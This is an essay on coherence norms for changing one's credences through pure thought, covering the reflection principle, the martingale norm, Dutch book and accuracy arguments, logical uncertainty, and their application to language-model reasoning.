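# Coherence norms for an AI's credence changes during pure deliberation

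## Changing one's mind without new evidence

In pure deliberation, an agent becomes more or less confident in a proposition through thinking alone. It might calculate, remember something or follow an argument to its end, without observing anything new. Probability theory has well-developed rules for how confidence should respond to new evidence, but the rules for deliberation are less settled. They have become practically useful since language models began to write out long reasoning before they answer. Much of the debate is about one proposed rule, that an agent's present confidence should equal the confidence it expects to have after thinking.

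In a simple arithmetic case, a student has to estimate the probability that 1,001 is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N whole numbers near N is prime, which for 1,001 gives 1/6.91, or 0.14. Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives 1/ln N as a reasonable guess before any divisibility tests. The student then notices that the number is odd. Half of all whole numbers are even, and none of those except 2 is prime, so her estimate doubles to 0.29. The number does not end in 5, which rules out a fifth of the odd numbers and multiplies her estimate by 5/4, to 0.36. Its digits add up to 2, so it is not divisible by 3, which multiplies her estimate by 3/2, to 0.54. Then she divides by 7, gets exactly 143, and lowers her estimate to 0.

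Just before that division, what should she have expected? Among numbers that survive the tests for 2, 3 and 5, one in seven is a multiple of 7. Had 7 failed to divide 1,001, her figure would have risen by a factor of 7/6, to 0.633. Her expected result was therefore

6/7 × 0.633 + 1/7 × 0 = 0.54,

exactly where she already stood. A likely small rise balanced an unlikely large fall.

Such numbers can guide action. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) gives an example in which a friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers ten to one that the number is composite. The same kind of mental arithmetic puts the chance of a prime at about 22 per cent. The bet is worth taking at any chance above one in eleven, so the estimate is enough to justify accepting it, even though the digits already determine whether the number is prime.

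### Credence, coherence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An agent's credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms: no credence is negative, every necessary truth has credence 1, and when A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each.

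The best-known argument for coherence uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she has spent $105 to get $100. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. One may object that a person can be confident and still dislike betting, or that losing money is a practical fault rather than a fault in one's beliefs. Partly because of such objections, some Bayesians prefer an argument from accuracy. They treat a credence as an estimate of a truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) and prove that for any incoherent set of credences, some other set is closer to the truth no matter which propositions are true.

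Coherence governs credences at a single time. Conditionalization governs change: on learning E, and nothing more, the agent's new credence in A should be her old credence in A given E,

Cr(A | E) = Cr(A & E) / Cr(E).

In effect, she gives zero credence to every possibility that E excludes and scales up the rest, keeping their proportions. There is a betting argument here too. Suppose her credence in A given E is 0.6 and her credence in E is 0.5, but she would move to 0.8 in A on learning E. A bookmaker buys from her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, with the sale called off if E is false. If E is true, he sells the ticket back to her at her new price of 80 cents. He makes 20 cents if E is true and nothing otherwise. By also betting 10 cents against E, at odds she thinks fair, he guarantees himself 10 cents either way. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the general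 argument and notes that it assumes the things the agent might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and that she does not mistake her evidence.

With these definitions the balance in the student's sum stops looking like luck. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the partition of things an agent might learn. If she learns Eᵢ, her later credence in A will be Cr(A | Eᵢ). Weighting each later credence by her present credence that she will arrive at it gives

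Σ Cr(Eᵢ) × Cr(A | Eᵢ) = Σ Cr(A & Eᵢ) = Cr(A).

The first step uses the definition of conditional credence. The second uses additivity, since the cases "A and Eᵢ" exclude one another and together make up A. The result is the law of total probability. The left-hand side is her expected later credence only if she is certain that she will conditionalize and that she will take herself to have learned Eᵢ only when Eᵢ is true. If she suspects that she will be tired, forgetful or deceived, the algebra still holds, but the left-hand side may no longer be her expected later credence.

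### Why the standard theory has no room for the example

The derivation does not cover the student because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent is certain of every logical truth, and so of everything that follows from what she knows. The equation 7 × 143 = 1,001 is a necessary truth, so a coherent agent gives it credence 1 from the start and gives "1,001 is prime" credence 0. Her credence in "1,001 is prime" given "7 does not divide 1,001" is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The identity then holds only as 0 = 0.

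*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, distinguishes empirical uncertainty, about how the world is, from logical uncertainty, about what a known computation will output. It says that a reasoner who obeys probability theory cannot have logical uncertainty. Yuan applies the same point to changes of mind. A coherent agent who accepts the axioms of arithmetic can still learn something those axioms leave open, such as the axioms' consistency, and conditionalize on it, but she cannot change her mind merely by thinking longer and proving something.

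The student's sum came out right because it fits a different problem, in which a number near 1,000 is drawn at random and one learns only that it is odd, then that it does not end in 5, and so on. Coherence and conditionalization apply to that draw. But the student knows which number she has, and conditionalizing on "the number is 1,001" would take her credence to 0 at once. She reaches 0.54 only by leaving aside the implications she has not yet worked out, and the axioms contain no rule for which implications an agent may leave aside.

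The agent also cannot simply add "1,001 is prime" to her list of possibilities. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, illustrates the problem with a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 10 to the power 100) is odd. One of the two answers implies a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. An agent who gives each answer credence 0.5 and accepts every implication should then value the bet at half a billion dollars or more. So a theory of logical uncertainty has to limit which inferences the agent draws as well as which truths she is certain of. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an agent needs to give credence 1 only to the truths she knows to be logical. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) uses probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair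 bets on unproved statements.

### What counts as pure deliberation

*Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) treats the subject as a paradox because the thinker ends up knowing something new using only what was already in her mind. Lombrozo answers that the same information can be easy or hard to use depending on its form. For example, it is easier to tell odd numbers from even ones in Arabic numerals than in Roman numerals. Form also matters in the student's case. In base 10, the last digit of 1,001 shows that it is odd and not a multiple of 5. In base 7 the number is written 2630, and the final zero shows that it is divisible by 7, which she had to find by division.

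A person deliberates purely when her credence changes without her senses contributing anything relevant to the question. For a language model, the counterpart is the chain of thought, the text the model writes before its final answer. The deliberation is pure if the model's weights stay fixed and the only text added to its context is its own. Lombrozo gives an example from GPT-4. Asked whether 420 is 60 per cent of 700, the model first answered no, then multiplied 0.60 by 700, got 420, and withdrew its answer.

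Some cases sit awkwardly on this line.

Recall can change a person's credences without new evidence or reasoning. If a student suddenly remembers from school that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, she has observed nothing, so the change is pure deliberation, but she has not reasoned either. The standard theory cannot represent this change, because it assumes that an agent's credences already reflect everything she has learned. In a model, recall and reasoning are hard to tell apart from the text, since a fact retrieved from training and a fact just derived can look identical. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, raise this as a concern about judging reasoning by its results, because a model that gets its right answers by retrieval may do badly where it has to take account of its situation.

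Simulation is closer to observation. If three interlocking gears sit in a row and the left one turns clockwise, most people work out which way the right one turns by picturing the gears moving. Lombrozo leaves open how far such thinking uses the same mechanisms as learning from observation, with mental images in place of the world. If it does, the result of a simulation is something like an instrument reading, and the agent has to consider how reliable the instrument is. Simulation still counts as pure deliberation, because the instrument is part of the agent.

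A language model usually generates text by random sampling, picking each next word, or piece of a word, by a weighted draw, so two runs on the same question may differ. The draw is a new event, but it provides no evidence about 1,001. It may determine which divisor the model tries, but not whether that divisor divides 1,001 evenly. Sampling is therefore best counted as part of deliberation, though where the draw shifts the answer directly, the change in credence is noise.

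The line between deliberation and observation is harder to draw when a reasoner uses tools. A student who reads a logical truth off a calculator has strictly made an observation, because she relies on the device being sound. So has a model that runs a program and reads the output. A web search is an observation on any view. The same theorem can come from deliberation for one person and observation for another. Yitang Zhang reached his bound on the gaps between primes, published in 2014, by deliberation. *Logical Induction* reports that the bound made it tempting to raise one's credence in the twin prime conjecture, but that was a response to a result learned from someone else. Experimenters do not always separate the two. For example, a study by He and colleagues counts as a model's later belief whatever it expresses after extended reasoning or after engaging with external evidence.

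### The agent's expectation and the observer's forecast

Three claims about credence change often travel under one name. The reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984 with a betting argument, concerns suppositions. On the supposition that her later credence in A will be r, the agent's present credence in A should be r:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Under the martingale norm, an agent's present credence should equal her own expectation of her later credence. (In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its present value.) Observer unpredictability is the separate claim that an outside observer cannot forecast which way the agent's credence will move.

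Reflection implies the martingale norm, as averaging over the possible later credences r shows, but the martingale norm does not imply reflection. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in a claim and thinks she is equally likely to end at 0.9 or 0.1. She expects to overreact, so her current credence in the claim is only 0.6 conditional on ending at 0.9, and 0.4 conditional on ending at 0.1. Her expected later credence is 0.5, as the martingale norm requires, but she violates reflection, which requires those conditional credences to be 0.9 and 0.1.

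Unpredictability to an observer is even further from the martingale norm. A teacher who chose 1,001 because it is 7 × 11 × 13 can predict with certainty that the student's credence will fall from 0.54 to 0, though the student has violated no norm. Asking many questions does not by itself help, since the teacher could choose a hundred multiples of 7 and predict a fall each time. Conversely, an agent who wrongly expects thinking to raise her credence violates the martingale norm, even if her actual changes average out to zero and no observer can predict them.

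Economists have found the same gap. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a theorem about agents who satisfy dynamic consistency, which roughly means that they still want to carry out their plans once the awaited signal arrives. Any such agent counts as a Bayesian with her own view of how signals arise. If that view is wrong, her updates will look non-Bayesian to an analyst who knows the true process. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a test that an analyst can run without knowing the process. For a Bayesian, average movement (the squared change in credence) must equal the average reduction in uncertainty, where a credence of p has uncertainty p(1 − p). For the student about to divide by 7, both are 0.049. But these averages use her probabilities, so an analyst's data will match them only if her probabilities fit the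 questions the analyst has collected.

He et al. test whether E[Δb | b = p] = 0, where b is a model's starting credence and Δb is the change in that credence. They estimate this by regression over many questions, so they average over questions and not over the model's own expectations. The test therefore measures observer unpredictability, meaning whether an observer who knows the starting credence could predict the average change.

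Calibration connects the observer's average to the agent's. An agent is calibrated on a set of questions if, for each credence p, a share p of the propositions to which she gives that credence are true. The student's method is close to calibrated on the numbers from 901 to 1,100. Of these 200 numbers, 54 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 30 of those are prime, a share of 0.56 compared with her credence of 0.54. Excluding multiples of 7 removes eight more, and 30 of the remaining 46 are prime, a share of 0.65 compared with her credence of 0.633.

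Calibration alone does not measure how much an agent knows, since she could stop at 0.54 for all 54 numbers and be about as well calibrated as before. The Brier score is a better measure. It is the average squared difference between credence and truth value, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. On the 54 numbers, she scores 0.25 if she stops at 0.54 and 0.19 if she divides by 7.

If an agent is calibrated before deliberating, a share p of the propositions to which she gives credence p are true. If her later credences in those same propositions are also calibrated, their average equals the share that are true, so the average change is zero. If an observer finds a predictable drift, the agent must therefore be miscalibrated on those propositions either before or after deliberating. The observer cannot tell which from the drift alone. For example, a student who starts too high and then calculates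 correctly will drift downwards as she corrects her initial error.

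## The reflection principle and the arguments for it

Bas van Fraassen put forward the reflection principle in "Belief and the Will" in 1984. An agent who obeys it treats her later self as an expert: supposing that her later credence in A will be r, she gives A credence r now. The martingale norm follows in one step. If she thinks her later credence will be one of r₁, …, rₙ, the law of total probability gives

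Cr₀(A) = Σ Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = rᵢ) × Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = rᵢ).

Reflection sets the last factor to rᵢ, which turns the sum into her expected later credence.

The converse fails, and the agent who expects to overreact is a counterexample. Her credence in A is 0.5, and she thinks she is equally likely to end at 0.9 or 0.1. But her credence in A is only 0.6 conditional on ending at 0.9, and 0.4 conditional on ending at 0.1, so she satisfies the martingale norm while violating reflection. Any argument that her credences are faulty must therefore support a norm stronger than the martingale norm.

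### A sure loss in three bets

Van Fraassen's original argument was a Dutch book argument. It has the same form as the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, with "her later credence in A is 0.9" replacing the evidence E. Briggs gives the bets in general form. For the overreactor, the bets are as follows.

Today the bookmaker buys from her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The sale lapses unless her later credence turns out to be 0.9. She thinks the price fair, because 0.6 is her credence in A on that supposition. He also makes a side bet with her at even odds: he pays her 15 cents if her later credence is 0.9, and she pays him 15 cents if it is anything else. She thinks this fair too, because her credence that she will end at 0.9 is 0.5. Then he waits. If she does reach 0.9, he sells her a ticket on A for 90 cents, which is by then her fair price. His gains, in cents,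 are:

| Outcome | Ticket bought today | Side bet | Ticket sold later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later credence 0.9, A true | +40 | −15 | −10 | +15 |
| Later credence 0.9, A false | −60 | −15 | +90 | +15 |
| Later credence not 0.9 | 0 | +15 | no sale | +15 |

In general, he gains d × (r − n) per dollar staked, where d is her credence that she will end at r and n is her present credence in A given that she will. In this example, the gain is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If n is larger than r, he takes the other side of every bet.

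The bookmaker need not know anything about A that the agent does not, but he must know in advance what she will pay later. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) stresses this condition, which goes back to Ian Hacking. If an agent only announces her odds as each date arrives, nobody can build a Dutch book against her. For a Dutch book to be possible, she must commit today to her later odds, either as a plan or as a prediction she is certain of.

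A simpler book works against anyone who violates the martingale norm. Van Fraassen (1995) notes in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* that an agent can price a ticket whose payout depends on any quantity, such as the inches of rain in Indianapolis. The quantity can also be her own later credence. Suppose her credence in A is 0.5 but she expects it to be 0.6 after thinking. The bookmaker buys a ticket on A from her for 50 cents and sells her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays her later credence in dollars. Let r be her credence when she finishes thinking. He then pays her r dollars on the second ticket and sells her back the first for r dollars, so he keeps 10 cents whatever r is. The same trades earn him nothing from the overreactor, whose present and expected credences are both 0.5.

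The main point of the Dutch book is that the overreactor is inconsistent, not that she loses money. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, treats the cunning bettor as a dramatic device and thinks that worries about whether anyone would meet such a person miss the underlying logic. The overreactor puts two prices on the same ticket on A. For the case where her credence reaches 0.9, she values the ticket at 60 cents if she fixes the price today and at 90 cents if she waits. Huttegger, following Frank Ramsey, therefore uses Dutch books to diagnose inconsistency. They don't determine how the agent should remove it, or whether removing it is worthwhile. The overreactor could change her present credences, resolve to respond differently to her own thinking, or tolerate the inconsistency.

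### Objections to the book

Many philosophers find reflection implausible for agents who expect to be drugged, forgetful or misled. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes two reactions to this. Some philosophers conclude that every Dutch book argument whose bets are spread over time is flawed, including the one for conditionalization. Others try to keep the argument for conditionalization and reject the one for reflection.

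Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher raised the practical objection that the agent will foresee the Dutch book and refuse the opening bets. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, defends the arguments against this objection. Skyrms explains that Maher models the agent's choices as a sequential decision problem, in which she considers her later choices before making the first one. If the overreactor can end the betting by refusing today's bets, she should refuse them.

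But refusal helps her only if it also prevents the later sale. Suppose the bookmaker will offer her the 90-cent ticket whatever she does today. By her current credences, there is an even chance that she will pay 90 cents for something worth 60, so she already expects to lose 15 cents. Today's bets are fair, so accepting them doesn't change her expected loss but makes it certain. If the bookmaker adds a cent to persuade her, she has reason to accept, and she then loses 14 cents for sure. The fault lies in how she expects to value the ticket later, and looking ahead does not remove it. Briggs finds Skyrms's reply compelling, and Skyrms came to think that he, Levi and Maher substantially agreed.

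David Christensen raised a more fundamental objection in 1991. He argued that believing A today and not-A tomorrow is no more inconsistent than one person believing A while another believes not-A. Suppose a bookmaker buys a ticket on A for 60 cents from someone with credence 0.6 and sells it for 90 cents to her friend, who has credence 0.9. Together the friends are certain to lose 30 cents, but neither is irrational. Defenders of reflection therefore need to explain why an agent's earlier and later selves should have to avoid such a loss when two friends do not.

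Briggs answers that people need some coherence over time to draw inferences and make plans. An agent may change her mind, but she should not adopt a policy for changing it that is senseless by her current standards. This supports reflection more if the overreactor plans to adopt a credence of 0.9 than if she only predicts it. She holds a plan now, so if it clashes with her present credence of 0.6, the clash is within her present state of mind and Christensen's comparison does not apply. The comparison still applies if she merely predicts that she will reach 0.9, as she might predict a friend's opinion. Someone who deliberates about a question usually intends to adopt the result, so the argument for reflection is stronger for deliberation than for a change that simply happens to her.

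Briggs separates the two Dutch books by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because both beliefs can't be true in any possible world. If she instead believes that she holds both beliefs, she is only self-doubting. She must be mistaken about something, but her belief about herself could be true.

Briggs tests whether a Dutch book reveals incoherence or self-doubt by holding fixed the bets the agent actually makes and considering how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where she has different credences and would not have made them. The book reveals incoherence only if those bets lose in every world. Suppose the overreactor in fact ends at 0.1, so that she has made only today's two bets and loses 15 cents. In a world where she ends at 0.9 and A is false, the same two bets would leave her 75 cents ahead, because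 she keeps the 60 cents from the ticket and wins the side bet. Her violation of reflection therefore reveals self-doubt. For conditionalization, Briggs adopts David Lewis's assumption that the agent cannot mistake her evidence, so only worlds where that evidence is true count. An agent who violates conditionalization loses in all of them.

Anna Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that the same assumption can turn self-doubt into incoherence. Suppose the overreactor ends at 0.1 and knows that she has. Her evidence then includes her later credence, so the worlds where she ends at 0.9 no longer count, and neither does the 75-cent gain in those worlds. She is now incoherent by the suppositional test, though the only change is that she knows her own credence. Mahtani finds it hard to see how self-knowledge could produce incoherence.

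In correspondence with Mahtani, Briggs accepted the verdict. On this view an agent must be certain that she will conditionalize, and doing so by luck is not enough. Mahtani replies with an example in which a reliable chess master tells someone watching a game that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator knows the rules, so she has all the information she needs to work out which player. She runs through the moves quickly and gets the right answer. She is confident of it but not quite certain that she has reasoned correctly, and it seems unreasonable to call her incoherent.

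After hearing from the chess master, the onlooker does nothing but deliberate, and her doubt is the ordinary doubt of anyone who has just done a calculation. If coherence required certainty that one will reason without error, no fallible thinker would be coherent. Mahtani's argument is the stronger one here, at least where thinking is concerned. Mahtani herself concludes that the two Dutch book arguments either both succeed or both fail.

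Mahtani's later paper, *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, offers a different standard, on which an agent is incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. This follows a standard definition of logical inconsistency, on which a set of sentences is inconsistent if they cannot all be true, whatever their non-logical words mean. By Mahtani's standard, the Dutch books for the probability axioms succeed, the one for reflection fails, and the status of the one for conditionalization remains open. The bets above show why the book for reflection fails. The overreactor pays 90 cents later because of what "her later credence in A is 0.9" means. If the sentence meant "it is snowing in Oslo", the bookmaker could learn nothing about her price from its truth.

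### Van Fraassen's defence without bets

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the principle on Dutch book arguments, because they depend on a model of decision that may be too simple. His new argument starts from a weather forecaster who announces a chance of rain in the evening and updates it the next morning using data that arrive overnight. Suppose the evening figure is 50 per cent, but his manual for handling the data leads to a morning figure below 20 per cent whatever the data are. Something is wrong even if nobody bets against him, because listeners normally take the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, and his own procedures make it a bad estimate.

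Van Fraassen connects this with accuracy by imagining a cruder forecaster, who announces "rain" when his probability is above two thirds and "some chance of rain" when it is between one third and two thirds. When he announces "rain" in the evening and "some chance of rain" the next morning on 100 occasions, one of the two sets of forecasts must be bad. If it rains on 66 of those days or fewer, his evening announcements are wrong more than a third of the time. If it rains on 67 or more, rain follows his morning announcements more than two thirds of the time.

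From such cases he draws the General Reflection Principle, which says that an agent's present opinion must lie within the range of the opinions she thinks she may later have. Applied only to credences in propositions, this looks much weaker than the principle of 1984, since it allows the overreactor's credence of 0.5, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. But van Fraassen also applies it to expectations of quantities, which makes it much stricter.

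Consider the profit on a ticket on A that the overreactor buys for 90 cents if her credence reaches 0.9, and does not buy otherwise. Once she has finished thinking, she will expect this profit to be zero. If her credence is 0.9, the price is fair, and if it is not, there is no purchase. So zero is the only later expectation she can foresee. Today, however, she expects

0.5 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90) = −15 cents,

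which is outside the range. To satisfy the rule for all such tickets, she must give A credence r on the supposition that she will end at r, and that is the original reflection principle. The derivation assumes that she will know her own later credence. It also shows how close the martingale norm is to reflection. Applied to A alone, the martingale norm lets the overreactor through, but applied to every quantity, including the profit on this ticket, it requires reflection.

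To defend the principle against counterexamples, van Fraassen appeals to the agent's integrity. In one example, a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to become materialists, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He should say that, now that he has been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than simply forecast his conversion as he might forecast grey hair. Van Fraassen compares merely forecasting the conversion to answering a marriage proposal by saying that one fully intends to marry, and that 78 per cent of such intentions lead to marriage. The statistic may be right, but the person giving this answer is no longer speaking as someone making a commitment.

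Van Fraassen argues that if an agent will have lost control of her thinking, her later state is not a genuine opinion of hers but something more like talking in her sleep. A counterexample must therefore describe either a change she can control, in which case she should commit herself to making it properly, or one she cannot, in which case reflection does not apply.

This defence is weakest in intermediate cases, such as fatigue, drink and infatuation, which van Fraassen acknowledges. A tired person still has opinions, and they are predictably worse. Denying that they are really hers protects the principle by narrowing what counts as an opinion. Richard Jeffrey preferred to amend the principle openly, limiting it to changes that the agent herself regards as reasonable. The two positions nearly agree about deliberation, since both imply that an agent who trusts her future reasoning should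 obey reflection.

### Learning that cannot be stated as a proposition

Van Fraassen became interested in reflection because he doubted that rational agents must always change their credences by conditionalization. If they need not, some other rule has to distinguish reasonable changes from arbitrary ones, and reflection partly does this. Jeffrey had a similar motive. His radical probabilism lets an agent learn from experience without becoming certain of any proposition.

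Suppose someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight, and her credence that it is green rather than blue rises from 0.5 to 0.7. She may have no sentence that captures exactly how the cloth looked, and so no E on which to conditionalize. Jeffrey's rule carries the shift through to her other credences. For a partition E₁, …, Eₙ,

Cr₁(A) = Σ Cr₀(A | Eᵢ) × Cr₁(Eᵢ).

If she thinks green cloth has a 0.2 chance of fading and blue cloth a 0.6 chance, her credence that this cloth will fade drops from 0.4 to 0.32. But the rule takes her new credence of 0.7 that the cloth is green as given, whether it came from a careful look or a whim.

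Brian Skyrms went further in 1990 with what he called black-box learning, which makes no assumptions about the structure of the experience. The agent knows only that something will happen and that she will have some credence in A afterwards. Huttegger's examples include an agent who expects information but cannot foresee what kind, one who cannot describe precisely what she learns, and one who is "just going to think about some topic".

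Thinking fits this description better than most observation does. The student about to divide 1,001 by 7 can list the possible results in advance, but someone starting a long proof cannot list the ideas that might occur to her, because she would already have to have thought of the decisive step to write it down. Yet she can say that she may end up with credence 0.2, 0.5 or 0.95 in the theorem, and assign a credence to each possibility. These propositions about her later credence form a partition, and reflection constrains her credences over it without any account of the thinking in between.

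The statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument as van Fraassen a year before him, in terms of expectations. Van Fraassen did not know of it when he wrote his own paper. Huttegger notes that Goldstein's version covers estimates of any quantity, not only credences. (Huttegger uses the name "martingale property" for the reflection principle itself, not for the martingale norm.)

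Huttegger also gives an argument that doesn't involve bets. Let Y be the agent's later credence in A, and measure a credence's inaccuracy by its squared distance from A's truth value. Her present credence in A conditional on Y has the lowest expected inaccuracy of all the credences she could adopt in response to knowing only Y. If she expects to adopt any other credence, she expects to be less accurate than she could be with the information she will have.

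The difference can be large, as in the overreactor's case. By her current credences, if she adopts 0.9 or 0.1, whichever her thinking suggests, her expected inaccuracy is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If she never thinks about the question and stays at 0.5, it is 0.25. If she thinks, but adopts 0.6 when the result is 0.9 and 0.4 when the result is 0.1, it is 0.24. Her thinking contains a little information, but she expects to be less accurate if she adopts its results unadjusted than if she never thinks about the question.

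Huttegger shows that this argument works for Bregman distances, a wide class of measures that includes squared distance. Under mild conditions, these are the only measures by which an agent should always regard her present expectation of a quantity as the best single estimate of it. A critic who rejects the requirement that expectations be best estimates must accept a measure of accuracy by which some agents should think a different credence more accurate than the one they hold.

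### What it means to regard a change as learning

Skyrms takes reflection to be a mark of genuine learning. The accuracy argument keeps this claim from being true by definition, because it gives "learning" a meaning that does not depend on reflection. An agent regards a change as learning if she thinks that, knowing only what her later credence will be, she could not improve on it. She may still expect that credence to be far from the truth in some cases, as long as she cannot now specify a correction that would make it more accurate on average.

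The condition is also stronger than expecting to become more accurate. Suppose the overreactor ended at 0.65 or 0.35 instead of 0.9 or 0.1. Her expected inaccuracy would be 0.2425, better than the 0.25 of not thinking, but she would still violate reflection because ending at 0.6 or 0.4 would be even more accurate in expectation. In ordinary terms, she would have learned something but drawn slightly too strong a conclusion from it.

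I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent who will conditionalize can never expect to lose by waiting for free evidence. Similar reasoning supports reflection on practical grounds, because an agent who obeys it cannot expect to do worse by thinking before she acts. Suppose the payoffs of her options depend only on whether A is true, and every option she has now will still be available later. If she ends with credence r in A, she will choose the best option for that credence. Because she obeys reflection, her present credence in A, supposing that she will end at r, is also r. On that supposition, she therefore expects the later choice to do at least as well as any option she could take now.

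Suppose the student can pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if 1,001 is prime. At her credence of 0.54, buying the ticket has an expected profit of about 4 cents. If she divides by 7 first, she has one chance in seven of finding out that the ticket is worthless and saving her 50 cents. The division is therefore worth about 7 cents to her. If the time and effort it takes are worth more to her than that, she should buy the ticket without dividing. Reflection guarantees that deliberation does no expected harm only if we ignore the time and effort it takes.

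The martingale norm does not provide even this guarantee. Suppose the overreactor is offered a ticket on A for 70 cents. If she decides now, she declines it. If she thinks first and acts on the result, she has an even chance of reaching a credence of 0.9 and buying the ticket, which she now considers worth 60 cents. Thinking therefore has an expected cost of 5 cents, although she does not expect it to change her credence on average. She would do better to think and then discount the result, but if she cannot trust herself to discount it, she has reason not to think about the question.

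### What the arguments assume about logical omniscience

For a logically omniscient agent, reflection about mathematics is almost trivial. She gives "1,001 is prime" credence 0, and does so on any supposition about her later state. Reflection therefore forbids her to allow any chance that she will later give it a higher credence. She violates the principle if, for example, she admits a one per cent chance that she will have credence 0.3 in it when tired. For deliberation, it matters whether the arguments for reflection still work for an agent who is uncertain now.

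The bookmaker's arithmetic still works when A is a mathematical claim. If A is "1,001 is prime", one row of the table describes something impossible, but he still gains 15 cents in every other row, and he can arrange the bets without knowing whether 1,001 is prime. The agent needs coherent credences only about A and her own later credence in A, and enough arithmetic to add up the bets.

The weak step in the argument is from a sure loss to incoherence. The student who pays 54 cents for a ticket on "1,001 is prime" is also certain to lose, whatever her later credences are. If a loss in every possible world is enough for incoherence, as it is in Briggs's test, she is incoherent merely because she has not finished the calculation. A Dutch book argument about deliberation therefore has to count only the losses that a bookmaker could arrange from her credences alone, without doing mathematics that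 she has not done. By that standard, the overreactor is still incoherent but the student is not. Mahtani's later definition also counts the student as coherent if "prime" may be reinterpreted, but it would still count someone as incoherent for being unsure whether a long formula of pure logic is valid.

Van Fraassen's forecaster raises a different difficulty. An outsider finds the flaw by working through the manual and seeing where every set of data leads. Pure deliberation adds no new data, so if the reasoning is deterministic, the "manual" leads to only one result, which is 0 for the student. An agent who knew that result would have no need to think. Van Fraassen avoids this problem by defining the range in terms of the later opinions that the agent herself thinks possible. But an agent with false beliefs about her own reasoning can then satisfy the rule, even if anyone who worked through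 her procedures could see that her credence was bound to fall. The appeal to integrity does not require omniscience, because a person can commit herself to reasoning carefully without knowing where the reasoning will lead.

Huttegger assumes that the agent's present credences obey the probability axioms over the worlds she considers possible. These can include worlds in which 1,001 is prime, and the proof does not depend on whether such worlds are really possible. But her credences about them must still be coherent, which again raises the problem of how many logical consequences she must recognise. This may be manageable for a single question, since the argument concerns only A and her later credence in A.

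Huttegger also requires that the agent can express, before she starts deliberating, every proposition about her later credence that the argument uses. This condition is mild if she is thinking about a theorem she can already state. She may invent new concepts along the way, because the argument uses only her final credence in the theorem. But if she ends up with a credence in a conjecture she could not have formulated at the start, reflection places no constraint on her earlier credence in it, because she had none.

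## Counterexamples to reflection and the qualified principles

Van Fraassen observed that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would derange him. An agent who foresees that her later credence will be worse than her present one seems right to ignore it, yet reflection requires her to adopt it now. Briggs sorts the published counterexamples into six kinds. They involve drugs, monks and a magician, but most have a close counterpart in ordinary thinking.

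### Six reasons to distrust a later credence

David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that gives anyone who takes it a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires a person who is certain she will take LSQ tonight to be 0.99 confident now that she will be able to fly. Thinking can distort credences in the same way when the thinker wants a particular answer. Someone who spends an evening listing reasons why her new business will succeed can predict that she will end up more confident. If she would have convinced herself whatever the merits of the business, her later confidence is no better evidence about the business than the drug's effect is about flying.

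Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, shows how obeying reflection in such cases would affect a person's choices. A bookmaker offers her a bet that pays $1 if she calls a coin toss correctly and loses her $2 if she doesn't. She thinks heads and tails equally likely, so she expects to lose 50 cents and declines. A harmless pill would make her certain of one outcome, and she thinks it equally likely to be heads or tails. If she obeyed reflection, she would now be sure of winning the bet she would make after taking the pill, so she ought to take the pill. But taking it amounts to choosing a side at random. Maher adds that a pill need not be a bad source of belief. If a benevolent genie would make the coin land the way the pill predicted, taking the pill would let her learn the outcome. So the objection to talking oneself into a view is that the resulting confidence has no connection with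 the truth, however it came about.

In William Talbott's example, a woman is eating spaghetti, which she has at one dinner in ten. She expects to forget this meal, and then her credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.10. Adopting that credence now, with the plate in front of her, would be absurd. Thinkers lose information in the same way whenever they lose track of earlier steps. The student who wondered whether 1,001 is prime had a credence of 0.54 after testing 2, 3 and 5. If she expects to forget her test for 3, she can predict that her credence will fall back to 0.36, but she has no reason to lower it now.

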